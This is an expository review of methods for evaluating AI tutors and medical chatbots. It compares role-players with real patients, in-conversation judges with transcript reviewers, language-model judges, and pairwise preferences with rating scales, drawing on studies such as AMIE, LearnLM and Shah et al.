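The study suggests that an actor's ignorance can be useful. The brief listed all the symptoms, but people without medical training did not always know which ones to mention. A doctor playing the student with the headache would probably have said at once that it came on suddenly, and the chatbot would have looked better, though the study had no group of doctors to confirm this. Similarly, a maths teacher playing a student knows which line of working a tutor needs to see, whereas a real student may only write "it's wrong".

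### From actors to real patients

AMIE is an experimental Google chatbot that interviews patients and suggests possible diagnoses. In earlier studies, trained actors played the patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 100 real patients at a clinic in Boston. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment, while a doctor watched on a shared screen and could step in.

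The supervising doctors never had to stop a chat on safety grounds, although in three cases they clarified or corrected something. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90 per cent of the 98 cases that the researchers analysed. AMIE had done well with actors and did reasonably well with patients too, which supports using role-play as an early test. But the patients were a selected group, because the clinic had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded mental health complaints and people who had only a phone.

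Real patients also did things an actor would be unlikely to do. Two turned out to want to discuss something other than the problem on their chart. One raised pregnancy and the other mental health, so the researchers had to exclude both conversations. An actor has a hidden worry only if someone writes it into the brief. The equivalent in tutoring might be a student who asks about quadratics but is worried about failing the year. Supervisors also noticed that older patients often needed a long time, partly because they typed slowly and partly because they had long medical histories and drug lists.

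When patients and doctors rated the conversations on the same criteria, both groups were mostly positive, but the doctors, who read the transcripts, tended to give higher ratings than the patients, who had taken part. This is a reason to be careful about assuming that an expert reader can tell how a conversation felt to the person having it.

The study had no comparison group of actors, so it cannot show how much their absence changed AMIE's results. A larger randomised study with patients across the United States was still under way in August 2026, when Google Research announced a video version of AMIE in *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*.

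### Can a language model play the student?

Simulated users would save most of the time that role-play takes. Komoravolu and Mrini (2025) argue for them in *Agent-Testing Agent*. Ten professional annotators took days to test a travel planner and a program that writes encyclopaedia articles, using personas they had invented. An automated tester that made up its own personas took 20 to 30 minutes and found a wider variety of failures.

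Finding faults doesn't require typical users, because a fault is worth fixing even if an unusual user finds it. Ranking tutors does, because one tutor may be better with talkative students and another with silent ones, so the winner can depend on the mix of students.

The study by Bean and colleagues shows how much simulated users can differ from people. The researchers repeated their experiment with a language model playing the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients identified a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than the human participants. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

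The simulated patients also did not reliably show which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated patients were ten percentage points better at choosing what to do in one scenario than in another, human participants were only about two or three points better, with a wide margin of error. How well simulated patients identified the conditions in a scenario was unrelated to how well human participants did.

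*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) explains that developers train language models to be helpful, so a model playing a user is also cooperative, consistent and quick to volunteer information. The paper cites recent studies in which replacing one simulated user with another changed the ranking of the systems under test. In an arena with simulated students, changing the model that plays them could therefore change the winner.

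The paper's solution is to write personas that match records of real users. The researchers reduced each conversation to 19 measurements of the user's messages, such as their length, how much information came at the start, and how often the user pushed back. A program then repeatedly revised the instructions for simulated users until their messages looked more like those of real people. Human judges took the improved simulated users for people 80.4 per cent of the time, nearly twice as often as the standard ones. Chatbots trained on conversations with the improved simulated users also became better at completing tasks for real people.

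Researchers could test teachers in the same way, by comparing role-players' messages with those of real students on the same topics to see whether the teachers wrote more, gave up less easily or accepted hints too quickly. By May 2024, the LearnLM team had transcripts from both paid learners and role-players, although the learners had chosen their own questions and the role-players had followed scenarios. Neither *LearnLM* nor *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* reports such a comparison.

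## Judging from inside the conversation and from the transcript

Google's role-players produced the transcripts and compared the two tutors after each match-up. The reviewers later answered similar questions about the same two conversations, but the two groups did not always choose the same tutor.

### What each judge can see

Suppose tutor B takes four minutes to send a hint about the quadratic. The teacher playing the fifteen-year-old sits through the wait, but in the transcript the hint comes straight after her question. She also knows how hard she had to think and whether the hint annoyed her, even if she typed neither. But she reads the lesson one message at a time while trying to stay in character, so she may not notice that tutor B praised a wrong line of working or never returned to the lost root 0, which a reviewer can check by scrolling back.

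A role-player is the better judge of whether a tutor was quick and pleasant to work with, while a reviewer is the better judge of errors, the order of the explanation and missed chances to teach. Neither can tell whether a student would have learnt anything, which has to be measured with a test.

In the team's December 2024 study, *LearnLM*, role-players rated how warm and how competent each tutor seemed, and how willing they would be to use it again. Warmth predicted willingness even after the team controlled for competence, so people who talk with a tutor may favour it partly for its manner.

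### Level for role-players, ahead for reviewers

In the 2025 arena, the team asked role-players, "In which conversation were you better able to achieve your learning goal?" Their answers put Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o in a tie for first place. The team asked reviewers, "Which tutor better helped the student achieve their learning goal?", and they clearly preferred Gemini.

*Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* does not give the role-players' win rates. But if Gemini was in every match-up, as seems likely, a level ranking means that role-players who had a preference split about evenly between Gemini and ChatGPT-4o. The two models would have met in about 333 match-ups. With that many votes, chance can move a percentage by five or six points either way, and by a little more if some role-players declared a tie. Reviewers chose Gemini over ChatGPT-4o 61 per cent of the time when asked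 which was the better tutor. Role-players answered a slightly different question, but the gap between the two groups is probably too big to be only chance.

The disagreement was also limited to one rival. Role-players still ranked Gemini above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-4o.

### The same pattern in December 2024

The team had seen a similar result five months earlier, in the December 2024 study. Reviewers preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o by 31 per cent, but to Gemini 1.5 Pro by only 13 per cent and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11 per cent. Role-players also preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o, but had no substantial preference between LearnLM and either of the other two.

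The team calls these percentages "preference strengths" and does not define them. Reviewers chose one of seven answers, from "first tutor was much better" through "about the same" to "second tutor was much better". The natural way to get a percentage is to code the answers from −3 to +3, with positive numbers favouring LearnLM, and divide the average by 3. A score of 100 per cent would mean every reviewer called LearnLM much better. On this reading, 31 per cent is an average just under 1, the code for "slightly better", and 11 per cent is an average of about a third of a point.

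Very different sets of opinions can produce the same average. If 33 out of 100 reviewers call LearnLM slightly better and the other 67 see no difference, the average is 33/300, or 11 per cent. It is also about 11 per cent if 58 call LearnLM "better" and 42 say the same of its rival, although nearly half the reviewers then prefer the rival.

Each match-up had one role-player but about three reviewers, so chance affected the reviewers' average less. The same small lead could therefore look like "no substantial preference" among the role-players and a clear preference among the reviewers.

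The team's side study in medicine suggests that this does happen, though the learners and reviewers may have disagreed very little. The 18 medical students who acted as learners had no decisive preference between LearnLM and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while the nine physician educators who read the transcripts consistently preferred LearnLM. But the students leaned towards LearnLM on all four of their questions, most strongly on which tutor was more enjoyable, by 9.9 per cent. The educators leaned towards it by only 6.1 per cent on better teaching. The students' 290 conversations made 145 pairs, whereas the educators could supply roughly three times as many comparisons.

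### Does a pleasing tutor teach less?

The team explains the 2025 result differently, saying that students often find something helpful in the moment that is not good teaching. It quotes an educator who had just talked to ChatGPT-4o and said, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it," but who, as a tutor, thought it was not good at all.

For support, the team cites a classroom experiment by Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*. The researchers randomly assigned students in an introductory physics course at Harvard to one of two versions of a class. An experienced lecturer explained how to solve a set of problems in one version, while in the other, students tried the problems in small groups before the lecturer went through the solutions. The students then swapped methods for a second class on another topic. After each class, they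 rated how much they felt they had learnt and took a test.

Students who had tried the problems first scored higher on the test but felt they had learnt less. Both differences were about half a standard deviation, which is large for a single class. The researchers think students took the extra effort as a sign that they were learning badly, while a smooth lecture made the material seem easier than it was.

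Tutor A, which solves the quadratic straight away, resembles the smooth lecture, and tutor B resembles the group work. So the experiment is good evidence that real students can prefer the tutor that teaches them less. It is weaker evidence about the arena, because the role-players were educators. A maths teacher doesn't struggle to find a common factor, so she can't mistake the struggle for bad teaching and has to guess how a student would feel.

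The role-players' comments suggest that they used this guess in different ways. Some judged as the student and liked getting the work done quickly. Others judged from outside the role, including one who complained that ChatGPT-4o had given them the answers and then told them they were ready for a test they would have failed. In a sample of comments from 2024, 33 per cent of role-players who preferred LearnLM mentioned being challenged, compared with 16 per cent of those who preferred another model. The latter group was more likely to mention clarity, the amount of information or the style of conversation, but only by four or five percentage points.

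The team's explanation therefore seems partly right. The physics experiment shows that a judgement from inside a lesson can be wrong. But no panel of experts watched the classes, so it doesn't show whether a judgement from outside is right.

### Other reasons for the gap

The two questions about the learning goal differ in meaning. If a student's goal is to finish an essay and the tutor writes it, the student has arguably achieved the goal. One role-player reported getting an essay out of ChatGPT-4o "pretty easily". But a reviewer asked which tutor *helped the student* is more likely to consider whether the student did any of the work.

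It is unclear which questions the role-players answered in December 2024. *LearnLM* lists four comparative questions for them in an appendix, about their overall preference, their learning goal, how well the tutor adapted and which experience was better. But its results describe their answers to two questions that are not on that list: which tutor "demonstrated better tutoring" and which was more like a very good human tutor.

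The two groups also answered different questions before comparing the tutors. Reviewers had just rated both conversations on a long rubric that rewards asking questions and holding back answers. The role-players in 2024 had instead rated the tutors' warmth, good intentions, competence and intelligence. These questions could have made the groups' preferences differ even if they had started with identical opinions. The team could have checked this by asking half of the reviewers for their preference before showing them the rubric, but it used the same order for everyone in both studies.

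Delays probably lost Gemini some role-players' votes in 2025, which could explain part of the gap. If so, the reviewers' verdict may be fairer, because slow test equipment has no bearing on how well a model teaches. Delays are less likely to explain the earlier study's results. The team looked for comments about response time in the 2024 sample, but response time was not among the six themes that best separated people who preferred LearnLM from people who preferred a rival.

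Finally, reviewers may reward teaching technique because it is easy to see in a transcript. A question such as "What do the two terms have in common?" looks like good tutoring whether or not it helps the student. If reviewers give credit for the question itself, they will overrate tutors that ask many questions.

### Human and AI tutors, read blind

In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how readers judge tutoring transcripts when there is no human student to report on the experience. They paired 210 conversations about primary-school maths problems, with a language model playing the student in each. In each pair, one tutor was a person with teaching experience and the other was MWPTutor, a program that runs GPT-4 under strict controls to prevent mistakes.

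The researchers hired 35 people who said they had taught, and five of them judged each pair. The judges did not know that any of the tutors or students were AI. For each of four qualities, they chose one tutor or called the two equal. The researchers counted +1 for each vote for MWPTutor, −1 for each vote for the human tutor and 0 for a tie, so a pair could score from −5 to +5. The table also gives Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement between judges (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

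| Quality | Average score | Agreement (Fleiss's kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | +0.65 | 0.25 |
| Scaffolding (helping the student reach the answer without giving it away) | +0.55 | 0.17 |
| Conciseness | +0.55 | 0.11 |
| Engagement | +0.25 | 0.22 |

MWPTutor led on all four, although its lead on engagement could be due to chance. The leads are small, and the human tutors were at some disadvantage because they knew they were teaching a machine and had no spellchecker.

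The engagement result shows that a transcript can mislead its readers, who in this case did not see the student's earlier attempt at each problem. When part of the attempt was right, MWPTutor continued from there, and readers found it much more engaging than the human tutor, with an average score of +1.42. When none of it was right, MWPTutor started again from the beginning, and its average score fell to −0.84. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues suspect that readers thought it was ignoring the student's work for no reason.

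The readers also saw only the first five messages, because longer conversations took too long to compare. They judged MWPTutor more concise than the human tutor, although its full conversations had more messages in 135 of the 210 pairs. The readers were following their instructions, which were to judge how much progress the tutor had made in the part they saw. But a tutor that started slowly and sped up later would have got no credit for speeding up. The arena avoided both problems by giving reviewers whole conversations along with the scenario.

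The study offers a little evidence that readers don't simply reward technique. The human tutors had labelled each of their messages with its purpose. Some were meant to make the student think, for example by focusing them on one step or probing what they understood. The more of these messages a tutor wrote, the worse readers rated that tutor's scaffolding against MWPTutor's, once a handful of pairs with no such messages were excluded. Readers may still have rewarded MWPTutor for doing the same thing in more polished language.

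### Actors and specialists in medicine

The studies of AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, also collected judgements from both patient-actors and specialist reviewers, and the two groups mostly agreed. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) compared AMIE with 20 primary care doctors in 149 scenarios. In each scenario, an actor playing the patient had two text chats of up to 20 minutes, one with AMIE and one with a doctor, in random order and without knowing which was which, then rated both. A specialist in the relevant field, who was given the correct diagnosis, later rated the same chats and the diagnoses and treatment plans that followed.

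Actors rated AMIE significantly higher on 24 of their 26 measures, and specialists did so on 28 of their 32. The actors' two exceptions were respect for privacy and acknowledging mistakes, which came up in only 41 cases. Specialists saw no clear difference in whether the advice avoided inappropriate treatment or contained invented facts, or in how well it handled follow-up and referral to more urgent or in-person care.

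The final version of the study, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), used 159 scenarios, with three specialists rating each. AMIE now led on 25 of the 26 measures rated by actors and 30 of the 32 rated by specialists. Some of that increase may come from having more ratings, which make small differences easier to detect.

Several things could explain why the actors and specialists agreed when the arena's two groups did not. Patients and specialists both want a clear explanation and a correct diagnosis, whereas a student may want the answer that a teacher wants the tutor to withhold. AMIE's lead was also large, partly because the doctors were not used to consulting by text chat. Finally, the 2024 paper describes the actors as medical students, junior doctors and nurse practitioners, so they may have known better than typical patients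 what a good consultation looks like.

The tallies also count measures rather than patients, so they show that both groups preferred AMIE on average, but not whether an actor and a specialist agreed about the same chat.

The supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025) distinguishes between the measures rated by the patient actors. A real illness can change how a patient feels during a consultation, so an actor may not be able to judge reliably whether the doctor put the patient at ease. An actor can judge the doctor's politeness much better. The same should be true of a teacher playing a student, who can report that a tutor was rude but can only guess whether a struggling fifteen-year-old would have felt encouraged.

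By August 2026, AMIE could hold video consultations, and the two groups no longer agreed on one point. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared it with ten doctors in 100 scenarios, with 15 professional actors as patients. A separate panel of 20 doctors assessed the recordings and transcripts, and gave AMIE 83 per cent of the available points on checklists written for each case and the human doctors 68 per cent. The panel also rated AMIE higher for empathy (82 per cent to 71) and for building a relationship with the patient (80 to 69).

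The actors preferred AMIE for assessing and explaining their condition. They saw no clear difference in empathy and slightly favoured the human doctors on rapport and partnership, though that difference could be due to chance. They did not share the panel's view that AMIE was clearly better at building relationships. In interviews, actors described AMIE as thorough and unhurried, but they preferred the doctors' natural rhythm and personal connection.

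The panel noticed other things, such as a consultation in which the patient moved the left knee when AMIE needed to see the right one, and AMIE did not comment.

This comparison was also less blind than the text studies, because AMIE's voice sounded synthetic. Some actors may have felt less connected to AMIE because they knew it was a machine. But the human doctors had to keep their cameras off to match AMIE, which had no face, and this probably reduced their rapport with the actors. Brodeur and colleagues found a similar gap with real patients, who rated their chats with AMIE lower than the doctors who read them did. Outside observers may tend to overestimate how good a conversation with a chatbot feels.

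### Do reviewers agree with each other?

The reliability of second-stage preferences depends on the reviewers, and tutoring is hard to judge consistently. The kappas in the human and AI tutor study were between 0.11 and 0.25, so readers agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. Short extracts and unverified teaching experience may have lowered the kappas. The researchers also counted ties as disagreements, which lowered them too.

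Neither *LearnLM* nor *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* reports a statistic for agreement between reviewers. The team could have calculated one, because it had about three people review each match-up, expecting them to differ. Without that statistic, readers cannot tell how often a different three reviewers would have preferred the other tutor.

Three reviewers are only a modest improvement on one. Suppose each independently has a 70 per cent chance of choosing the tutor that a very large panel would choose. The majority of three will then choose that tutor about 78 per cent of the time, and the majority of five about 84 per cent, so a single match-up would still often have the wrong winner.

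The ranking can still be reliable, because it averages hundreds of match-ups. If there are *n* match-ups with *k* reviewers each, the variance of the average, which measures how much chance affects it, is roughly

C/*n* + R/(*nk*)

where C is how much the match-ups really differ from one another and R is how much reviewers differ about the same match-up. Extra reviewers shrink only the second part. If C and R are equal, going from one reviewer to three makes the margin of error about 18 per cent smaller, while holding three times as many match-ups with one reviewer each makes it about 42 per cent smaller. But every new match-up needs someone to act out two more conversations, so paying for more reviewers may be the cheaper choice. Having at least two also lets the organisers measure agreement.

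Adding reviewers will not remove a bias they all share. If teachers in general overrate tutors that ask questions, a hundred teachers will agree with each other and still overrate those tutors.

### Could a language model do the reviewing?

A language model would be an obvious replacement for the second pool of experts because it can read thousands of transcripts at little cost. Whether its verdicts would match theirs seems to depend on how narrow the question is and how much guidance the model gets.

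Pal Chowdhury and colleagues gave their 210 pairs to GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, with the same definitions that the human readers had. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers recorded a tie if its two choices differed. All three models overwhelmingly chose MWPTutor on all four qualities. People had also preferred it, but only slightly, and the models' scores correlated little with theirs across the pairs. A company that relied on these models would have picked the same winner as the teachers but badly overestimated its lead. The researchers suspect that language models favour text written by other language models.

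The AMIE team got a better result with a more careful method. The team first showed AMIE some consultations with the specialists' ratings and had it explain each rating. They then gave AMIE five of these worked examples, one for each point on the scale, and asked it to rate a new consultation. For four measures of conversation quality, they checked how often AMIE's ratings ranked a pair of consultations in the same order as the median of three specialists' ratings. According to the supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, AMIE agreed with the median order about as often as a single specialist did.

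If anything, the comparison favoured the specialists, because each one's own rating helped to set the median. But AMIE was judging its own consultations against those of human doctors, and the specialists usually preferred AMIE's. A judge that always voted for AMIE would therefore have agreed with them much of the time. The team reports comparing its method with random guessing, including guesses weighted by how often each side won, but not with a judge that always chose AMIE.

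These judges are all from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better. In the 2026 video study, Nagda and colleagues used a language model to score versions of AMIE during development, but they warn that its scores varied somewhat from run to run and might not match those of clinicians. They still don't consider automatic scoring a suitable replacement for studies with human experts. Their main text gives no figure for agreement between the model and the doctors or among the doctors.

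Google's learning team could run a stricter test on the arena's existing data. Each match-up has about three human verdicts, so the team could leave out one reviewer at a time and check whether a language model predicts the remaining verdicts as well as that reviewer does. The judging model should come from a company that has no tutor in the match-up. The team would also need to report the results separately for each pair of tutors, since a model that judges reliably when GPT-4o loses badly may be little help when Gemini and ChatGPT-4o are close.

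## Pairwise preferences compared with rating scales

Google's reviewers rated each of two tutors on a 25-item rubric and then said which one they preferred. Few organisers have the resources to ask for both ratings and preferences on every conversation, and the two methods don't always produce the same winner.

### What each answer leaves out

With pairwise preferences, reviewers don't need a shared idea of what a score means. Suppose two reviewers read both lessons on x² + 2x = 0. One gives tutor A 4 out of 7 and tutor B 6, while the other, a harsher marker, gives them 2 and 4. Their scores for each tutor differ by two points, but both reviewers think tutor B's lesson was better, and a pairwise preference records only that agreement. Pairwise preferences can also show differences that are too small for the scale. Two good tutors may both get 6, but a reviewer who has just read both lessons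 may still be able to say whose hint was clearer.

Pairwise preferences are misleading when both tutors are bad. Suppose tutor C divides an equation by x, which loses the root 0, and tells the student that −2 is the only root. Tutor D gives both roots but calls the question stupid. Most reviewers would probably choose D, since its answer is at least correct. If they all did, D would win 100 per cent of its match-ups with C, which is also the most an excellent tutor could win against a decent one. On a rating scale, scores of 1 and 2 out of 7 would show that a school should use neither.

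Ratings also show roughly how far apart two tutors are, and a rubric helps to show why. When there are many tutors, ratings require fewer judgements than pairwise comparisons. Thirteen tutors form 78 possible pairs, but an organiser can rate them in 13 batches, one for each tutor.

That saving is smaller than it looks, because people's use of a scale changes over time. When Smith and colleagues tested ways of judging chatbots, the average ratings depended heavily on the day, perhaps because different workers were online. The researchers therefore had to collect ratings for all their chatbots at once. Someone who adds a fourteenth tutor a month later can't safely compare its scores with the old ones, and may have to pay for new ratings of the other thirteen.

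### Can a score do everything a comparison can?

One argument for always collecting scores is that they seem to contain everything a preference does, and more. If tutor A got 4 and tutor B got 6, we can tell that B came out ahead, but we can't recover those scores from knowing only that B is better. The data processing inequality in information theory formalises this idea. It states that processing data cannot add information about the thing the data describe.

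Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, accept the inequality but reject the conclusion. The argument assumes that an order derived from people's scores is as accurate as the order they would give if asked directly. If people make more mistakes when scoring, the derived order will contain those mistakes.

The researchers tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They recruited 100 people for each task and randomly assigned each person to give numbers or compare items in pairs. In the age task, some people estimated the ages of people in photographs and others said which of two people was older. The researchers turned the numbers into comparisons, counting a tie as half an error. The table gives the figures from the later version of the work, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah,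 Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015). The tagline and search-result tasks had no correct answers, so their "error" is how often people disagreed with each other.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
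| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparison had the lower error in six of the seven tasks, so ordering items by their scores isn't always more accurate. But several of the differences in error are small, and one shrank between versions. The 2014 paper had reported a 46 per cent error for scoring distances.

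Judging taglines, the exception, is one of the two tasks most like judging a tutor, because it requires an opinion about quality. Random choices would have produced disagreement half the time, so disagreement rates of 44 and 42 per cent mean that people agreed only slightly more often than chance under either method. Pairwise comparison did slightly better than rating with search results. On this evidence, it has a clear advantage for judging circles and piano notes and little or none for matters of taste.

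Comparing was faster mainly because people had fewer answers to give. The comparison version showed the same items in pairs, so people seem to have given one answer for every two that the scorers gave. Ten photographs took 31 seconds as five comparisons and 70 seconds as ten estimates, which is six or seven seconds per answer in both cases. Reviewers of tutoring transcripts probably spend most of their time reading, so they would save much less by comparing if they had to read both lessons anyway.

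### When comparison wins

A comparison gives only one of two answers, so it has to be more accurate than a score to be worth as much. Shah and colleagues worked out how much more with a simple model. Each item has a true quality, and a score is that quality plus a random error. A comparison depends on the difference between two true qualities plus a random error of its own. Suppose people make *n* judgements, spread evenly over *d* items. The average squared error in the estimated quality of an item is then

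scoring: *s*² × *d*/*n*

comparing: between *b*₁ × *c*² × *d*/*n* and *b*₂ × *c*² × *d*/*n*

where *s* is the typical size of the error in a score and *c* the typical size of the error in a comparison. The multipliers *b*₁ and *b*₂ depend on how far apart the items are relative to *c*. If one tutor always beats another, the verdicts don't reveal by how much, and comparison becomes a poor way to measure the gap.

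Since *d*/*n* appears in both lines, it cancels out. Comparison is certain to be better if *b*₂*c*² is less than *s*², and scoring is certain to be better if *b*₁*c*² is greater than *s*². Collecting more judgements or adding more tutors doesn't change which method is better, so an organiser can choose between them with a small pilot.

However, the proof leaves a wide gap between those two cases. With the multipliers in the 2014 version, comparison is guaranteed to do better only if *c*² is at least 80 times smaller than *s*². Most real projects would fall in the gap.

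Suppose a reviewer compares two tutors of nearly equal quality by silently scoring both and reporting only which score was higher. If the errors follow a bell curve of known width, a standard result in statistics implies that about 157 of these verdicts are needed to measure the gap between the tutors as precisely as 100 pairs of scores. If judging the tutors together removes about 36 per cent of the variance in the reviewer's judgement of the gap, 100 verdicts are as precise as 100 pairs of scores, and if it removes more, the verdicts are more precise.

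People don't seem to compare items by scoring each one in their heads, though. In *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) used six of the seven tasks to test whether the 2,017 direct comparisons followed the same pattern as the 1,671 derived from scores. They did not, and a difference that large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. The test could not determine which method is more accurate.

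Shah and colleagues also tested combined answers from several people, repeatedly drawing five scorers and five comparers at random for three of the tasks. Comparison produced a more accurate order on all three. The rank correlation with the true order, where 1 is perfect, was 0.55 for comparison and 0.09 for scoring on distances, 0.51 and 0.30 on piano notes, and 0.28 and 0.13 on spelling mistakes. Comparison also gave better estimates of the actual distances and pitches, but scoring was very slightly better at estimating the number of spelling mistakes. An organiser who only wants a ranking therefore has more reason to use comparisons than one who wants to know how good each tutor is.

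The 2014 paper recommends a pilot on items with known answers, to measure the error of each method before choosing one. Arena organisers can't do this directly because nobody knows a tutor's true quality. They could plant obvious mistakes in some transcripts, but catching those is easier than choosing between two competent lessons.

### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

In an early study of language models, ratings and pairwise preferences disagreed more often than not. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, used 500 pairs of answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small model from that year. Thirteen online workers rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others compared the answers in pairs, choosing the better one or calling them equal. The researchers combined three people's judgements of each item, then checked whether the higher-rated answer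 was also the preferred one.

The paper reports that ratings and pairwise preferences disagreed in 58 per cent of the comparisons judged by people. Its detailed results give 59.4 per cent for people and 58 per cent for GPT-3.5, which judged them too, so the text seems to have swapped the two figures. Most of the disagreements involved a tie. In 45 per cent of pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, while the two methods produced opposite winners in only 14 per cent. When both produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time.

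People also disagreed with each other when they used the same method. The study compared one person's preferences with the majority view of three others, giving half a mark when only one side had called a tie, and found 62.7 per cent agreement. Scored the same way, agreement between ratings and preferences was almost identical, at about 63 per cent (40.6 per cent full matches plus half of the 45 per cent where only one method gave a tie).

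The choice of method may still have made a difference. Combining three people's answers should have removed some of the noise, so one might have expected the methods to agree better than they did. But different people did the rating and the comparing, so we can't tell from this study how much of the disagreement came from the method and how much from the judges.

A smaller test in the same paper gives further reason to doubt that the headline figure reflects a clash between ratings and preferences. The researchers showed people both answers at once and asked them to rate each from 1 to 7. The winners by these ratings differed from the winners by the original, separate ratings in 58 per cent of 500 comparisons. Two ways of collecting ratings therefore produced different winners about as often as ratings and preferences did. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people notice different qualities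 when they see two answers together. Near-ties and ordinary inconsistency could also explain much of the disagreement.

The paper does not settle how rating and comparing affect what people notice. According to its abstract, people rate dense answers higher but prefer accuracy when they compare answers. In one of its worked examples, however, the people comparing answers chose the dense one, and the people rating marked it down.

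Whether people gave preferences or ratings also affected which of two improved systems looked better. The researchers trained one scoring model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its preferences. Alpaca then wrote 64 answers to each question, and each scoring model selected the answer it scored highest. People judged the selected answers, along with ordinary Alpaca answers, against those of an older OpenAI model. When people gave preferences, the system using the preference-trained scoring model beat ordinary Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one using the ratings-trained model beat it by 5.3. When people gave ratings, the improvements were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively.

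The order of the two systems reversed, but the second gap is only 0.7 points, and with 553 questions, chance can move a win rate by about four points. A more cautious reading is that preferences showed a difference between the systems and ratings did not. The same could easily happen with two similar tutors.

### Five methods on the same chatbots

Smith and colleagues tested five evaluation methods by comparing BlenderBot3B, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, with three related models. One had no minimum reply length and so wrote shorter messages. Another had only 90 million parameters. The third was trained on Reddit posts but had no further training on dialogue.

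The researchers expected BlenderBot3B to be the best of the four chatbots and treated a higher win rate for it as a sign of a more sensitive method. These are its win rates when people judged which chatbot they would prefer to talk to.

| Method | Against the version with shorter replies | Against the smaller version | Against the version without dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two replies at every turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
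| Compare two whole conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Compare two conversations that each chatbot held with itself | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Rate each reply | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Rate the whole conversation | 58% | 60% | 71% |

A different method comes top in each column. The results also changed with the question. When people compared whole conversations and chose the speaker that sounded more human, BlenderBot3B beat the version without dialogue training only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent when they rated whole conversations.

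Not all of these gaps come from the difference between comparing and rating. The people who compared whole conversations read transcripts of other people's chats, while those who gave ratings had just talked to the chatbot themselves. The researchers suspect that a nonsensical reply is more obvious to someone in the middle of a conversation, which would help the raters.

The 93 per cent figure also partly reflects how it was calculated. The researchers ignored the first reply and credited each conversation to whichever chatbot had won more turns. When every choice was counted equally, the figure was 80 per cent. The whole-conversation ratings came from an average of only 68 conversations per chatbot and question, so differences of a few points in the middle column mean little.

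Ratings of whole conversations varied more across separate portions of the data than the other methods' results did. They also seemed to depend most on how the chatbot finished, because people's ratings of the last few replies best predicted their overall score. Psychologists call this a *recency effect*. In tutoring, it could favour a tutor that ends with warm praise after a muddled explanation. Judging every turn would avoid this, but nobody would judge whether the lesson worked as a whole.

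The researchers also mixed the methods, using one turn-by-turn choice for every five comparisons of whole conversations that the chatbots held with themselves. The mixture gave win rates of 80, 54 and 69 per cent, which were close to the whole-conversation results and showed very little of the turn-by-turn method's advantage in the last column.

### Newer evidence from human judges

Experts judging art agreed more when they compared paintings than when they scored them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts did both with the same paintings. Their preferences were more consistent than their scores in at least 14 of 15 combinations of painting type and quality judged. The advantage was largest for overall merit and smallest for the use of colour. The paper's explanation is that comparison helps most when the standard is vague. "Which tutor demonstrated better tutoring?"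 is about as vague as overall merit, so Google had good reason to ask for a comparison.

*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found, with only eight participants, that people compared captions faster than they rated them and agreed with each other more when comparing. The study converted the ratings into comparisons and left out pairs with equal ratings, so ties can't explain the higher agreement, as they may have in the study by Bansal and colleagues.

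Comparison helps less with a question that people naturally answer yes or no. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) reports a pilot study on how to judge whether a chatbot's reply was reasonable. The researchers considered pairwise comparison but settled on a yes-or-no rating, because people who have to choose between two reasonable replies must choose on some other basis, which adds noise. They give no figures for the pilot, but the reasoning is convincing. If neither tutor has made a mathematical error, reviewers can only guess which was more accurate. In Google's May 2024 study, accuracy was the only one of five questions on which reviewers had no preference.

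Ratings can be very consistent if organisers prepare raters well. In *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), 1,934 people rated chatbot answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as fluency and local knowledge, in 47 languages and regional varieties. Their agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84). The organisers had written a detailed guide for each quality, screened out unreliable raters and trained experts in each language to give the others feedback.

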